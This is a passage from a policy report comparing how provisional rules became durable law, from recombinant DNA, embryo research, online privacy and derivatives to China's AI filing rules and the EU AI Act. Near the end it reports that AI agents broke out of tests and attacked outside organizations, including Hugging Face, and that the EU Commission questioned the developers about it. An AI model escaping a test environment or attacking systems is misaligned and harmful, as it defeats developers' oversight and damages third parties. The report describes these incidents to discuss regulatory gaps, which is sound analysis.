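Fredrickson preferred guidelines to regulations largely because they would be easier to change, but he couldn't change them for the first thirty months. He wrote that they clearly needed revision within six months but contained no procedure for it. The rewrite had to get through hearings, lawsuits and a departmental legal review before it took effect in January 1979. Even so, Walters estimates that Asilomar and the committee together set the research back by two or three years at most.

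Once a revision procedure existed, NIH relaxed the rules quickly. Experts on infection thought it very unlikely that anyone could turn K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 percent of studies, into an epidemic germ. NIH lowered the precautions for many K-12 experiments in January 1980 and exempted K-12 research altogether in July 1981. In April 1981, David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, joined a proposal to make the guidelines a voluntary code without penalties. In February 1982, the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

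A statute passed in 1977 might well have written into law precautions that looked excessive by 1980, so there is a good case that the scientists were right to resist one. But their system coped partly because the experiments turned out to be safer than feared. If they had turned out to be dangerous, NIH could not have stopped a company from continuing them.

The advisory committee survived by taking on new work. In the mid-1980s it began preparing for public reviews of proposals to put genes into patients, and it continued these reviews after the FDA had built up its own expertise. An NIH director tried to abolish the committee in 1996 but met wide opposition. In April 2019, NIH (2019) ended the committee's reviews of individual trials and its role in biosafety, because the trials already needed FDA clearance, and renamed the committee to reflect a broader remit for emerging biotechnologies.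 The guidelines gave the committee's functions little protection, since NIH amended them with a notice after receiving 43 comments, without involving Congress. Some commenters had argued that the guidelines protected those functions better than a charter would.

The guidelines have lasted half a century as a condition of NIH grants. In August 2026 NIH (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover most research on human biohazards in the institutions it supports, again as a condition of its grants. That condition applies to a smaller share of research than it once did. According to Walters, industry's spending on health research tripled to $18.6 billion between 1986 and 1995, while federal spending doubled to $13.4 billion. Frontier AI developers rely on private money, so a government that wanted to copy NIH would first need to find something else that the companies could not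 do without.

### Embryo research in Britain

In July 1978 Lesley Brown gave birth to Louise, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Doctors could now create human embryos in a dish, but British law did not specifically cover what they could do with the embryos they did not implant. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to study the issue. Its 1984 report recommended a statutory authority to license fertility treatment and research, and a ban on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

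The 14-day limit had some basis in biology. On about the fifteenth day, a line called the primitive streak forms, after which the embryo can no longer become twins. An American government board had proposed the same limit in 1979. The limit was also easy to accept because scientists then struggled to keep embryos alive anywhere near that long, as *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* points out.

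Many members of Parliament wanted to ban the research instead. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned it, but the bill later ran out of parliamentary time. A month after the vote, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded a Voluntary Licensing Authority. The archive catalogue AIM25 describes it as an interim measure until the government legislated. Its members included doctors, scientists and lay people, and Mary Donaldson, a former Lord Mayor of London, chaired it.

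The authority was cheap to run. It cost £82,000 in 1985–86, a minister told the Commons, according to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament. The Medical Research Council paid for it out of its government grant and supplied the small secretariat. The authority's members visited clinics, approved those that followed its guidelines and published reports on what they found. They had no legal powers, so when the Humana Hospital Wellington, a private hospital in London, insisted on transferring more embryos to patients than the guidelines allowed, the authority could only withdraw its approval.

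Some opponents objected to the authority because it behaved well. A writer in The Spectator (1986) complained that the two professional bodies had rushed into a "legislative vacuum" and that routine press coverage of their first report showed embryo experiments becoming an accepted part of national life. The complaint fairly described how a provisional rule can settle a question before a legislature does, though Parliament could have filled the vacuum at any time.

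The government was slow to legislate. It issued a consultation paper in December 1986 and received almost 200 detailed responses by the following June (Hansard, 1988), then published a plan for legislation. *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo*, in The Scientist, reported that ministers avoided choosing a side by letting MPs choose between licensed research and what was in effect a ban. No bill followed for two years. In 1989 the Voluntary Licensing Authority renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority to remind ministers that it was waiting for them to replace it. That October a health minister was still promising a bill "at the earliest opportunity" (Hansard, 1989).

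Few bodies campaign for their own abolition, and Fredrickson, for example, hoped that nobody would revive the bills on recombinant DNA. The American and British groups most likely differed because they expected different outcomes if no law passed. American biologists expected to carry on under NIH's guidelines. British researchers faced a Parliament that had already voted once to outlaw their work, so a licensing statute was their best protection against a ban.

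In April 1990, a few days before the decisive Commons vote, a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London reported the first pregnancies after testing embryos for inherited disease. MPs then backed licensed research by 364 to 193. Opposition had fallen by only 45 votes since Powell's bill in 1985, while support had grown by almost 300, so most of the change probably came from members who had missed the earlier vote, held on a quiet Friday. Creating a regulator was crucial to passing the act because it promised public accountability, according to *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of clinic staff. Clinics had already tolerated oversight by a voluntary authority for five years.

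The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority took over from the voluntary authority in August 1991 and inherited much from it. The biologist Anne McLaren had served on Warnock's committee and then on the voluntary authority before joining the statutory one. Clinics already knew how to apply for approval and prepare for a visiting team, and the act made these inspections a legal duty. The new authority's first code of practice allowed no more than three embryos per treatment, close to the old guideline of three or exceptionally four. The act also wrote the 14-day limit into law, so scientists who broke it now risked prison rather than a colleague's disapproval. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)* puts the maximum sentence for the gravest offences at ten years. Licence fees gave the authority its own income, which the voluntary body had lacked.

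The act defined an embryo as one in which fertilisation was complete, but the method that produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 involves no fertilisation. In November 2001 a judge ruled that the act did not cover human embryos made that way. Parliament passed an emergency law against reproductive cloning within three weeks, and higher courts later read the original act broadly enough to include these embryos. Legislators and judges thus adapted the law to the new technique five years after it appeared. The authority also survived a plan to abolish it and hand its work to other agencies, which ministers announced in 2010 and dropped in 2013.

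### Online privacy

US regulation of websites began with a 1998 survey by staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. They looked at more than 1,400 sites and found that at least 85 percent collected personal information. Only 14 percent of the commercial sites in their random sample gave any notice of what they did with it, and about 2 percent had a comprehensive privacy policy. The commission asked Congress for a law to protect children's privacy and gave industry more time to show that it could protect adults' privacy without one.

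Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act that October, four months after the report. The commission relied on self-regulation to protect everyone else. It measured progress against four principles: telling people what a site collects, giving them a choice about its use, letting them see their own data, and keeping it secure. In July 1999 a majority of commissioners still thought legislation was premature, although only about a tenth of sites in a university survey addressed all four principles.

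The next survey changed their minds. By 2000, 88 percent of a random sample of sites posted some kind of privacy statement, but just 20 percent of those collecting personal information at least partly applied all four principles. Only 8 percent displayed a seal from an industry certification program. In May 2000 the commission voted three to two to ask Congress for a law that would set basic standards and let an agency write detailed rules.

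Congress passed no such law, and the FTC dropped its request under a new chairman, Timothy Muris, whom George W. Bush appointed in 2001. That October, Muris announced that it was too soon to legislate. He promised to increase the staff and money for privacy enforcement by half, and he created the national Do Not Call list. He also argued, reasonably, that a financial privacy law had just made banks send their customers "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". The law that the FTC wanted in 2000 also relied heavily on notices. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor's *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) later estimated that an American would need about 200 hours a year to read the policies of every site they visited. A law passed in 2000 might therefore have entrenched a weak remedy.

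A privacy law would at least have given an agency something to amend. Without one, the FTC relied mainly on its general power against deceptive practices. It could pursue a company for breaking its own privacy policy, which gave companies a reason to promise little. Many of the industry programs shrank or closed once the threat of legislation was gone. Robert Gellman and Pam Dixon traced several of them in *Many Failures* (2011). For example, a group of data brokers adopted privacy principles in 1997 and disbanded in 2001, and an advertising campaign called the Privacy Leadership Initiative lasted about two years.

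Meanwhile, American internet advertising, a business built on personal data, grew from $8 billion in revenue in 2000 to about $125 billion in 2019, by the industry's own figures. The FTC then had around 40 full-time staff working on privacy. Two penalties from 2019 show what the missing law would have changed. YouTube and its parent company, Google, paid $170 million for collecting children's data, because the 1998 act let the FTC seek fines for a first offence. Facebook paid $5 billion over adults' data, but the commission could demand it only because Facebook had broken a 2012 settlement.

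### Derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Standard derivatives trade publicly on futures exchanges, under rules that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces. By the 1990s banks were also writing huge numbers of them privately, or "over the counter", and the CFTC had exempted many of these from most of its rules.

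In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the commission, published a paper asking whether that market needed more disclosure, more capital or other safeguards. The paper contained no draft rules. The same day Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said they had "grave concerns" about her action. They worried partly that her inquiry might imply that these contracts were futures. A futures contract made off an exchange could be void, so a bank that had lost money on one might refuse to pay.

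In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed with more than $1 trillion in derivatives on its books, and fourteen financial firms put up $3.6 billion to rescue it. Congress nevertheless barred the CFTC from making new derivatives rules until the following spring, in the same October spending act that contained the children's privacy law. Born left the commission in 1999, and her successor joined the other regulators in recommending an exemption for contracts between sophisticated parties.

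The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 wrote that exemption into law. It barred both federal commissions from regulating most over-the-counter derivatives and preempted state gambling laws, meaning that states could no longer apply those laws to them. Congress had in effect made the lack of regulation durable. The FTC could have renewed its request for a privacy law in any year after 2001, but a CFTC chairman who came to share Born's doubts would have needed new legislation before acting on them.

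The face value of outstanding derivatives contracts grew from $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Face value greatly exaggerates the money at risk, but the commission found that market value also grew about sixfold, from $3.2 trillion to $20.3 trillion. The insurance group AIG had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities without setting aside enough money to meet its obligations. It ran out of cash in September 2008, and the government eventually committed more than $180 billion to rescue it.

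A majority of the inquiry commission called the act of 2000 a turning point on the way to the crisis. Its Republican members dissented and put more weight on other causes, such as the housing bubble. They had a point, because mortgage lenders would have made plenty of bad loans without derivatives. It's also hard to know what Born would have done, since she had only asked questions and the contracts that later sank AIG were a small part of the market in 1998. A rule requiring sellers to post collateral might have stopped AIG from selling so much protection, but other rules might not have.

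The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 reversed most of the exemption. Many standard contracts must now go through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both. Dealers must register, and trades must be reported to a database. The CFTC took on most of this new market, but Gary Gensler, then its chairman, said in 2012 that its staff was only about a tenth larger than in the 1990s. The agency missed many of its statutory deadlines for writing rules, and a court struck down its limits on speculative positions that year. Banks persuaded Congress to repeal most of one provision in 2014, through another year-end spending act, but the core of the law, including central clearing, survived.

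### Comparing the eight cases

| Case | Years from first rule to durable body | Trigger | Who held the expertise | Industry's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 14 (1838–1852) | Deadly explosions | Franklin Institute | Divided, with support for licensing among western owners |
| Radio | 5 (1922–1927) | Court ruling against Hoover | Broadcasters and Commerce Department | Wanted a regulator |
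| Drugs | 24 (1938–1962) | Thalidomide | FDA reviewers | Mostly opposed |
| Trade | 47 (1948–1995) | Bargaining among members | Negotiators and GATT staff | Exporters for, protected industries against |
| Recombinant DNA | None after 50 (1976–2026) | No accident occurred | Biologists and NIH | Companies complied voluntarily, scientists fought a statute |
| Embryo research | 6 (1985–1991) | Threat of a ban | Doctors and scientists | Researchers wanted a statute |
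| Online privacy | None for adults after 21 (1998–2019) | No single shock | Companies | Preferred self-regulation |
| Derivatives | 12 (1998–2010) | Financial crisis | Dealers | Opposed |

The start dates involve some judgment. Radio would take 15 years if the count began with the act of 1912, and the derivatives row starts with Born's questions, which were not yet a rule. With the dates as given, the median is 13 years for the six completed cases and about 18 if the two unfinished ones are included. Companies made their first pledges on frontier AI in July 2023.

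Radio and embryo research got statutes the fastest, and in both cases the people facing regulation wanted one because they feared something worse, which was interference for broadcasters and prison for embryologists. Disasters also produced laws, but more slowly, and in the case of derivatives at enormous cost. Expertise seems to affect whether a law works more than whether it passes. NIH had access to the country's best molecular biologists and never got a statute, while Congress gave the CFTC authority over a market that dealers understood much better than its staff did.

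These eight cases cannot establish how likely a provisional AI rule is to become durable. They are a small sample, included because they are instructive and well documented, and a different author could have chosen eight others. Rules that lasted are also easier to find, because a regulator leaves archives and court cases, while a forgotten pledge leaves almost nothing. The data brokers' principles are on record mainly because privacy advocates wrote their history. If hundreds of such schemes have vanished, the share that become durable is much lower than the six in eight seen here.

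Comparisons within a single case suffer less from this problem. In 1998 the same agency asked about the same websites for children and adults, but only children got a law, within months. Selection can't easily explain that difference. More likely, few companies wanted to be seen opposing protection for children. Similarly, the steamboat acts of 1838 and 1852 applied to the same rivers, and British clinics dealt with a voluntary licensing body and then a statutory one. These comparisons support claims about what a legal power or a salaried inspector adds.

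Another fair objection is that steamboats and medicines changed slowly compared with AI, though not every case was slow. The derivatives market grew sevenfold in under eight years, and radio stations multiplied even faster in the early 1920s. Hearings, votes and lawsuits also don't get much shorter when a technology moves faster, so the durations in the table may still be a rough guide to how long legislatures need. AI regulators are less likely to have as much time to learn from a provisional rule. Congress had more than a decade of failed steamboat inspections to study, and Britain's voluntary authority gained experience with clinics for six years before a statutory body replaced it. An AI testing office may have only months with one model before its developer releases the next.

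## Binding rules in China and the European Union, 2021 to 2026

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published a draft rule on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final version took effect that August. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act two years earlier, but the proposal's central duties still do not apply. China's agencies called their rule "interim" and can replace it at any time, whereas the EU's law is permanent and only its legislature can change it. The legislature amended the law in 2026, mainly to postpone the central duties.

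| Rule | First public draft | Applies from | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 |
| China: synthetic media | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 |
| China: generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| China: labels on AI-generated content | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 |
| China: human-like services | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 |
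| EU: banned practices | April 2021 | February 2025 | 45 |
| EU: general-purpose models | December 2022 | August 2025 (enforceable from August 2026) | 32 (44) |
| EU: transparency | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 |
| EU: high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 |
| EU: high-risk systems in regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 87 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because each Chinese rule is a fairly short text that agencies can issue on their own authority. The closest Chinese equivalent to the AI Act would be a general AI law. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), such a law has been in the State Council's legislative plan since 2023, but the legislature has not passed it.

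### How China turned filing into approval

China first regulated the algorithms that decide what people see in feeds, shops and search results. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), lists the main duties in the rules of March 2022. Companies may not use a customer's habits to set unreasonably different prices, for example, and they must let users turn off personalized recommendations. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilize people also had to file their algorithms with the regulator. The deadline was ten working days after launch, as quoted in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, so companies could launch before filing. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) recounts how the synthetic media rules of January 2023 extended filing to AI-generated images, video and voices, and how the generative AI rule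 then extended it to large language models.

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is milder than the draft of April 2023, which would have required generated content to be true and accurate, with fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final text calls for "effective measures" from providers to improve accuracy and sets no fines of its own. It also does not cover companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Penalties come from existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws have no relevant provision, regulators can issue warnings and order corrections, and they can suspend a service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked.

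Article 17 of the measures contains the main obligation. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under the 2022 procedure. A company that wants to launch a chatbot in practice goes through rather more than that:

1. It tests its training data and its model against a national safety standard and writes up the results.
2. It files the algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration and, separately, files the generative AI service with the administration's provincial office. The lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing".
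3. Officials test the model themselves, usually several times, and the company makes changes between rounds.
4. The central administration adds the service to a public list, and the company must display the model's name and filing number in its product.

A company that only builds an application on somebody else's filed model can skip most of this and register with the local office.

The standard sets out what a model has to do to pass. An earlier version from 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, already required companies to submit an assessment report when they filed. Under that version, a company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It drew 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it was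 supposed to refuse, but no more than 5 percent of those it was supposed to answer, so a company couldn't pass with a chatbot that avoided every sensitive topic. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, most of the work goes into content control, and developers have to filter illegal material out of the training data at several stages.

Article 17 doesn't mention officials testing models before launch. The measures simply refer to the algorithm filing of 2022, which ChinaTalk's sources described as largely a formality, but the procedure for generative AI is much harder. In another case of conversion, the Cyberspace Administration turned a duty to notify into a power of approval, as the FDA's reviewers had done. This seems to have taken the Cyberspace Administration months, compared with about twenty years for the FDA's reviewers. The drawback is that companies can't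 look the procedure up, and ChinaTalk's sources repeatedly complained that it was poorly formalized and kept changing.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing. The total reached 988 by the end of June 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and 1,245 by the end of October, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator completed 133 filings in September and October, or about two a day. Registrations of applications built on filed models are growing much faster, from 68 in May and June to 224 in September and October, which brought their total to 955. This lighter procedure now accounts for most of the growth. UDN's *大陸生成式AI用戶破7億 普及率逾5成 從「嘗鮮」走入日常* (2026), citing a report from China's internet information centre, puts the number of people in the country using generative AI by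 the middle of 2026 at more than 700 million, over half the population.

These totals show that paperwork has kept up with deployment, but they don't measure how good the tests are. The current standard is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Its translators at Georgetown University doubted that officials could enforce its stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

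### More layers, but no general law

Since 2023, Chinese agencies have mostly added rules alongside the Interim Measures instead of rewriting them. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have needed one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that China has the most complete rules of any country on what models produce, but none that cover AI agents, which act on a user's behalf.

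In October 2025 China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add a provision on AI, which took effect in January 2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes the amendment's new language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. The provision gave AI oversight a statutory basis for the first time, though a limited one. It commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening supervision, but it places no duty on developers and does not require anyone to file a model.

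Five agencies issued the newest interim measures, which cover AI companions, on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to keep up an emotional interaction, according to the definition translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), so they exclude ordinary customer service bots. Providers must carry out safety assessments, take steps against addiction, and give minors and elderly users extra protection, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). One human-like service completed its filing in September and October.

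Within a few weeks that spring, other agencies also released trial rules on ethics reviews (from ten departments), a set of standards for humanoid robots, and a draft on digital avatars, according to the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*.

China has promised a general AI law but has not yet passed one. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said that the government would speed up "foundational" and comprehensive AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). He also promised grace periods for companies, trial schemes for particular industries, and regular reviews to amend outdated provisions, Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* reports. Developers would have to disclose incidents and security flaws. Meanwhile, on 6 November the legislature's standing committee ratified an agreement to found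 a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

### Whether "interim" matters in China

The Interim Measures fail the first test of hardening, but the word "interim" is a poor guide to how long rules last in China. The government's interim regulations on value-added tax lasted from 1994 until a law replaced them in January 2026. The agencies could replace the labelling rules as easily as the Interim Measures, even though the labelling rules don't have "interim" in their title.

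The measures do much better on money, staff and power. Unlike the steamboat act of 1838, China's rule went to a regulator that had policed online content for about a decade, had offices throughout the country and was backed by the authority of a Communist Party commission. The regulator can keep a chatbot off the market or have one removed. It did not need a new budget, a new building or its first inspectors, which probably explains the speed better than the short text does.

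It is harder to judge whether the filing rule would survive opposition. China hasn't had a change of government, and no large company is known to have openly defied the rule. That could mean the rule is strong, or that Chinese companies don't openly defy the party on any issue. The best evidence of durability is that other rules now depend on the filing system. Companion services, for instance, go through the same filing, so abolishing the register would leave the rules for those services without their main tool.

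The regulator seems to have made its interim rules durable in practice, at least as long as the party wants to control what chatbots tell people. The rules protect much less against other dangers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* finds that the measures mainly target harmful content and security problems, with much less on catastrophic risks. They also exclude models that a company has not offered to the public, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally for a year without filing it. Officials already examine models before release and could fairly easily extend those reviews to catastrophic risks, but nobody outside the government has a legal way to make them do so.

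### The AI Act and its late addition

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed regulating AI through product-safety rules, much like those for lifts and toys. The proposal banned a few uses, such as the scoring of citizens by governments. It required "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or form part of a medical device, to meet safety requirements before being sold. For chatbots and deepfakes, it mostly required only a label.

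This design depends on knowing what a system is for. A large language model has no single purpose, and the proposal did not mention such models. The member states added "general purpose" AI to their version in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, though they had been working on the idea for months. Parliament added its own rules in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising AI start-ups to protect, argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on the models themselves. The negotiators agreed on binding duties in December.

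The act took effect on 1 August 2024. It defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can do a wide range of distinct tasks well (quoted in Schwab et al.). All providers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to this group. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

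To fill in the details, independent experts wrote a Code of Practice with input from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

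The code is voluntary, but unlike a White House pledge, it is backed by legal duties. A company that does not sign must still meet those duties and show the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, how it does so. By refusing to sign, Meta gave up a convenient way to prove compliance but remained bound by the same duties.

The code's effect on models used outside Europe is disputed. Schwab and colleagues review the argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and just add paperwork for European customers, so the act won't spread abroad as the EU's privacy law did. Others reply that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that building a separate model for each market would cost too much. The second argument seems stronger for dangerous capabilities. A developer that has tested and secured a model for Europe has little reason to undo that work elsewhere,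 although it could release the model elsewhere first.

### Why the high-risk duties moved

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, to delay them. Under its proposal, the duties would start some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or by a final deadline if that took too long. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates and adopted the amendments just before the original deadline. Most high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

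Late technical standards were the first cause. The act requires a company's system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard turns this requirement into something an engineer can test. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the work by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first draft standard went out for public comment only in October 2025.

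Many national governments also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would inspect high-risk systems and approve the organizations that certify them. Without approved certifiers, some products couldn't legally have gone on sale.

Companies also pressed publicly for delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled it out the next day. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness was widely cited in Brussels, called for a pause on the high-risk rules. In November the Commission proposed one. Meanwhile, the American government was attacking EU technology laws in general.

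The standards were already late before the companies published their letter, so the lobbying can't have caused that delay, except perhaps indirectly, since companies supplied many of the experts writing the standards. In the letter, the companies also asked for a pause on the rules for general-purpose models, but the Commission had a finished code and a single enforcer for those rules, and it kept to its date. The companies lobbied the Commission on both sets of duties in the same month, and only the duties without a working system for compliance and enforcement were postponed. This is fairly good evidence that readiness mattered most.

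The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two sets of duties fall on different companies. The rules on general-purpose models mainly burden a few developers, most of them American, whereas the high-risk rules affect thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers. European politicians may have listened more to their own industry. The law also didn't force the Commission to seek a delay, since official standards are optional and the act lets the Commission write its own specifications if they are late. Most likely, late standards and missing authorities made some delay hard to avoid, and industry pressure made the Commission willing to ask for it after first refusing.

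Later events support the view that the system wasn't ready. Certain users of high-risk AI, including public bodies, must assess its effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft template for the assessment in November 2026, more than three months after the duty was originally due to take effect.

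The best argument for the postponement is that a duty nobody can apply does little good and may do harm. Large companies can hire lawyers to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means, but a small one might guess wrong and pay for compliance twice, or drop the product. Inspections that begin before competent inspectors exist can become a formality, as they did on steamboats after 1838. If the EU uses the extra time to finish the standards and staff the authorities, it may get better enforcement in 2028 than it would have had in 2026.

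Opponents of the postponement can point out that the act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must eventually bring their older systems into line. The 16-month delay leaves job applicants and borrowers unprotected for that period, and because of the exemption, every hiring tool sold during it could stay outside the rules for years. The delay also rewarded companies that had not prepared, and they may reasonably expect another. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that the repeated delays show the act has faltered.

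Postponing the certification duties was probably right, since most of the certifiers did not exist. The exemption is harder to defend, because legislators could have changed the dates and still required systems sold after August 2026 to comply once the standards were ready.

EU lawmakers moved quickly on AI-generated sexual images. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after its chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real people. The amendments that delayed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that generate such images without consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It needed no technical standard, and, as with the children's privacy law of 1998, hardly anyone wanted to argue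 against it.

### The AI Office and its first cases

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and order corrections. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, although a developer might earn more than that from an early release. On paper, these powers far exceed those any American federal body has over AI companies.

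The office is small for that job. In 2025 the Commission put its staff at more than 125, many of whom work on research funding and industrial policy rather than enforcement. It reportedly opened in 2024 with about €46.5 million from existing programmes. Because it is part of the Commission's digital department, it lacks the separate budget line that an independent agency would have. It can draw on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Omnibus also extended its supervision to AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to those built into the largest platforms and search engines.

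In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, which Uuk summarizes, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised a more specific worry about capacity. The most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, such as how much computation they used or how a model performed in a safety test. The signatories want the EU to build the means to check these reports. Without that ability, a regulator that can fine a company 3 percent of its turnover may not know when to do so.

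The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. His firm represents providers, so he probably saw some of them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

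In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organizations during tests. The Commission asked both companies about these incidents in October and sent further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The November questions covered how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected the EU, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

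The act may not apply to these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether an escape from a test changes that. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't cover the testing phase but argued that they start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. That result is sensible, but the wording of the exemption gives the companies a real argument against it. The drafters assumed that a model could do serious harm only after someone had released it. China's Interim Measures have the same gap, for much the same reason.

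In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The procedural rules for such cases are not final. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that under an October draft, certain investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

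Proceedings would also be politically difficult. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in the summer of 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price." The AI Act passes the first test of hardening, has at least modest staff and money, and gives the Commission strong powers. But the AI Office answers to the same commissioners who negotiate with Washington over trade, and they could quietly leave those powers unused without amending the law.

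## Government pledges and testing institutes, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the EU's AI Office, the American and British institutes that test frontier models cannot compel a developer to do anything. They can test a model before release only if its developer lets them. Both institutes date from November 2023, when both governments were relying mainly on company promises for AI safety.

### What sixteen companies promised the White House

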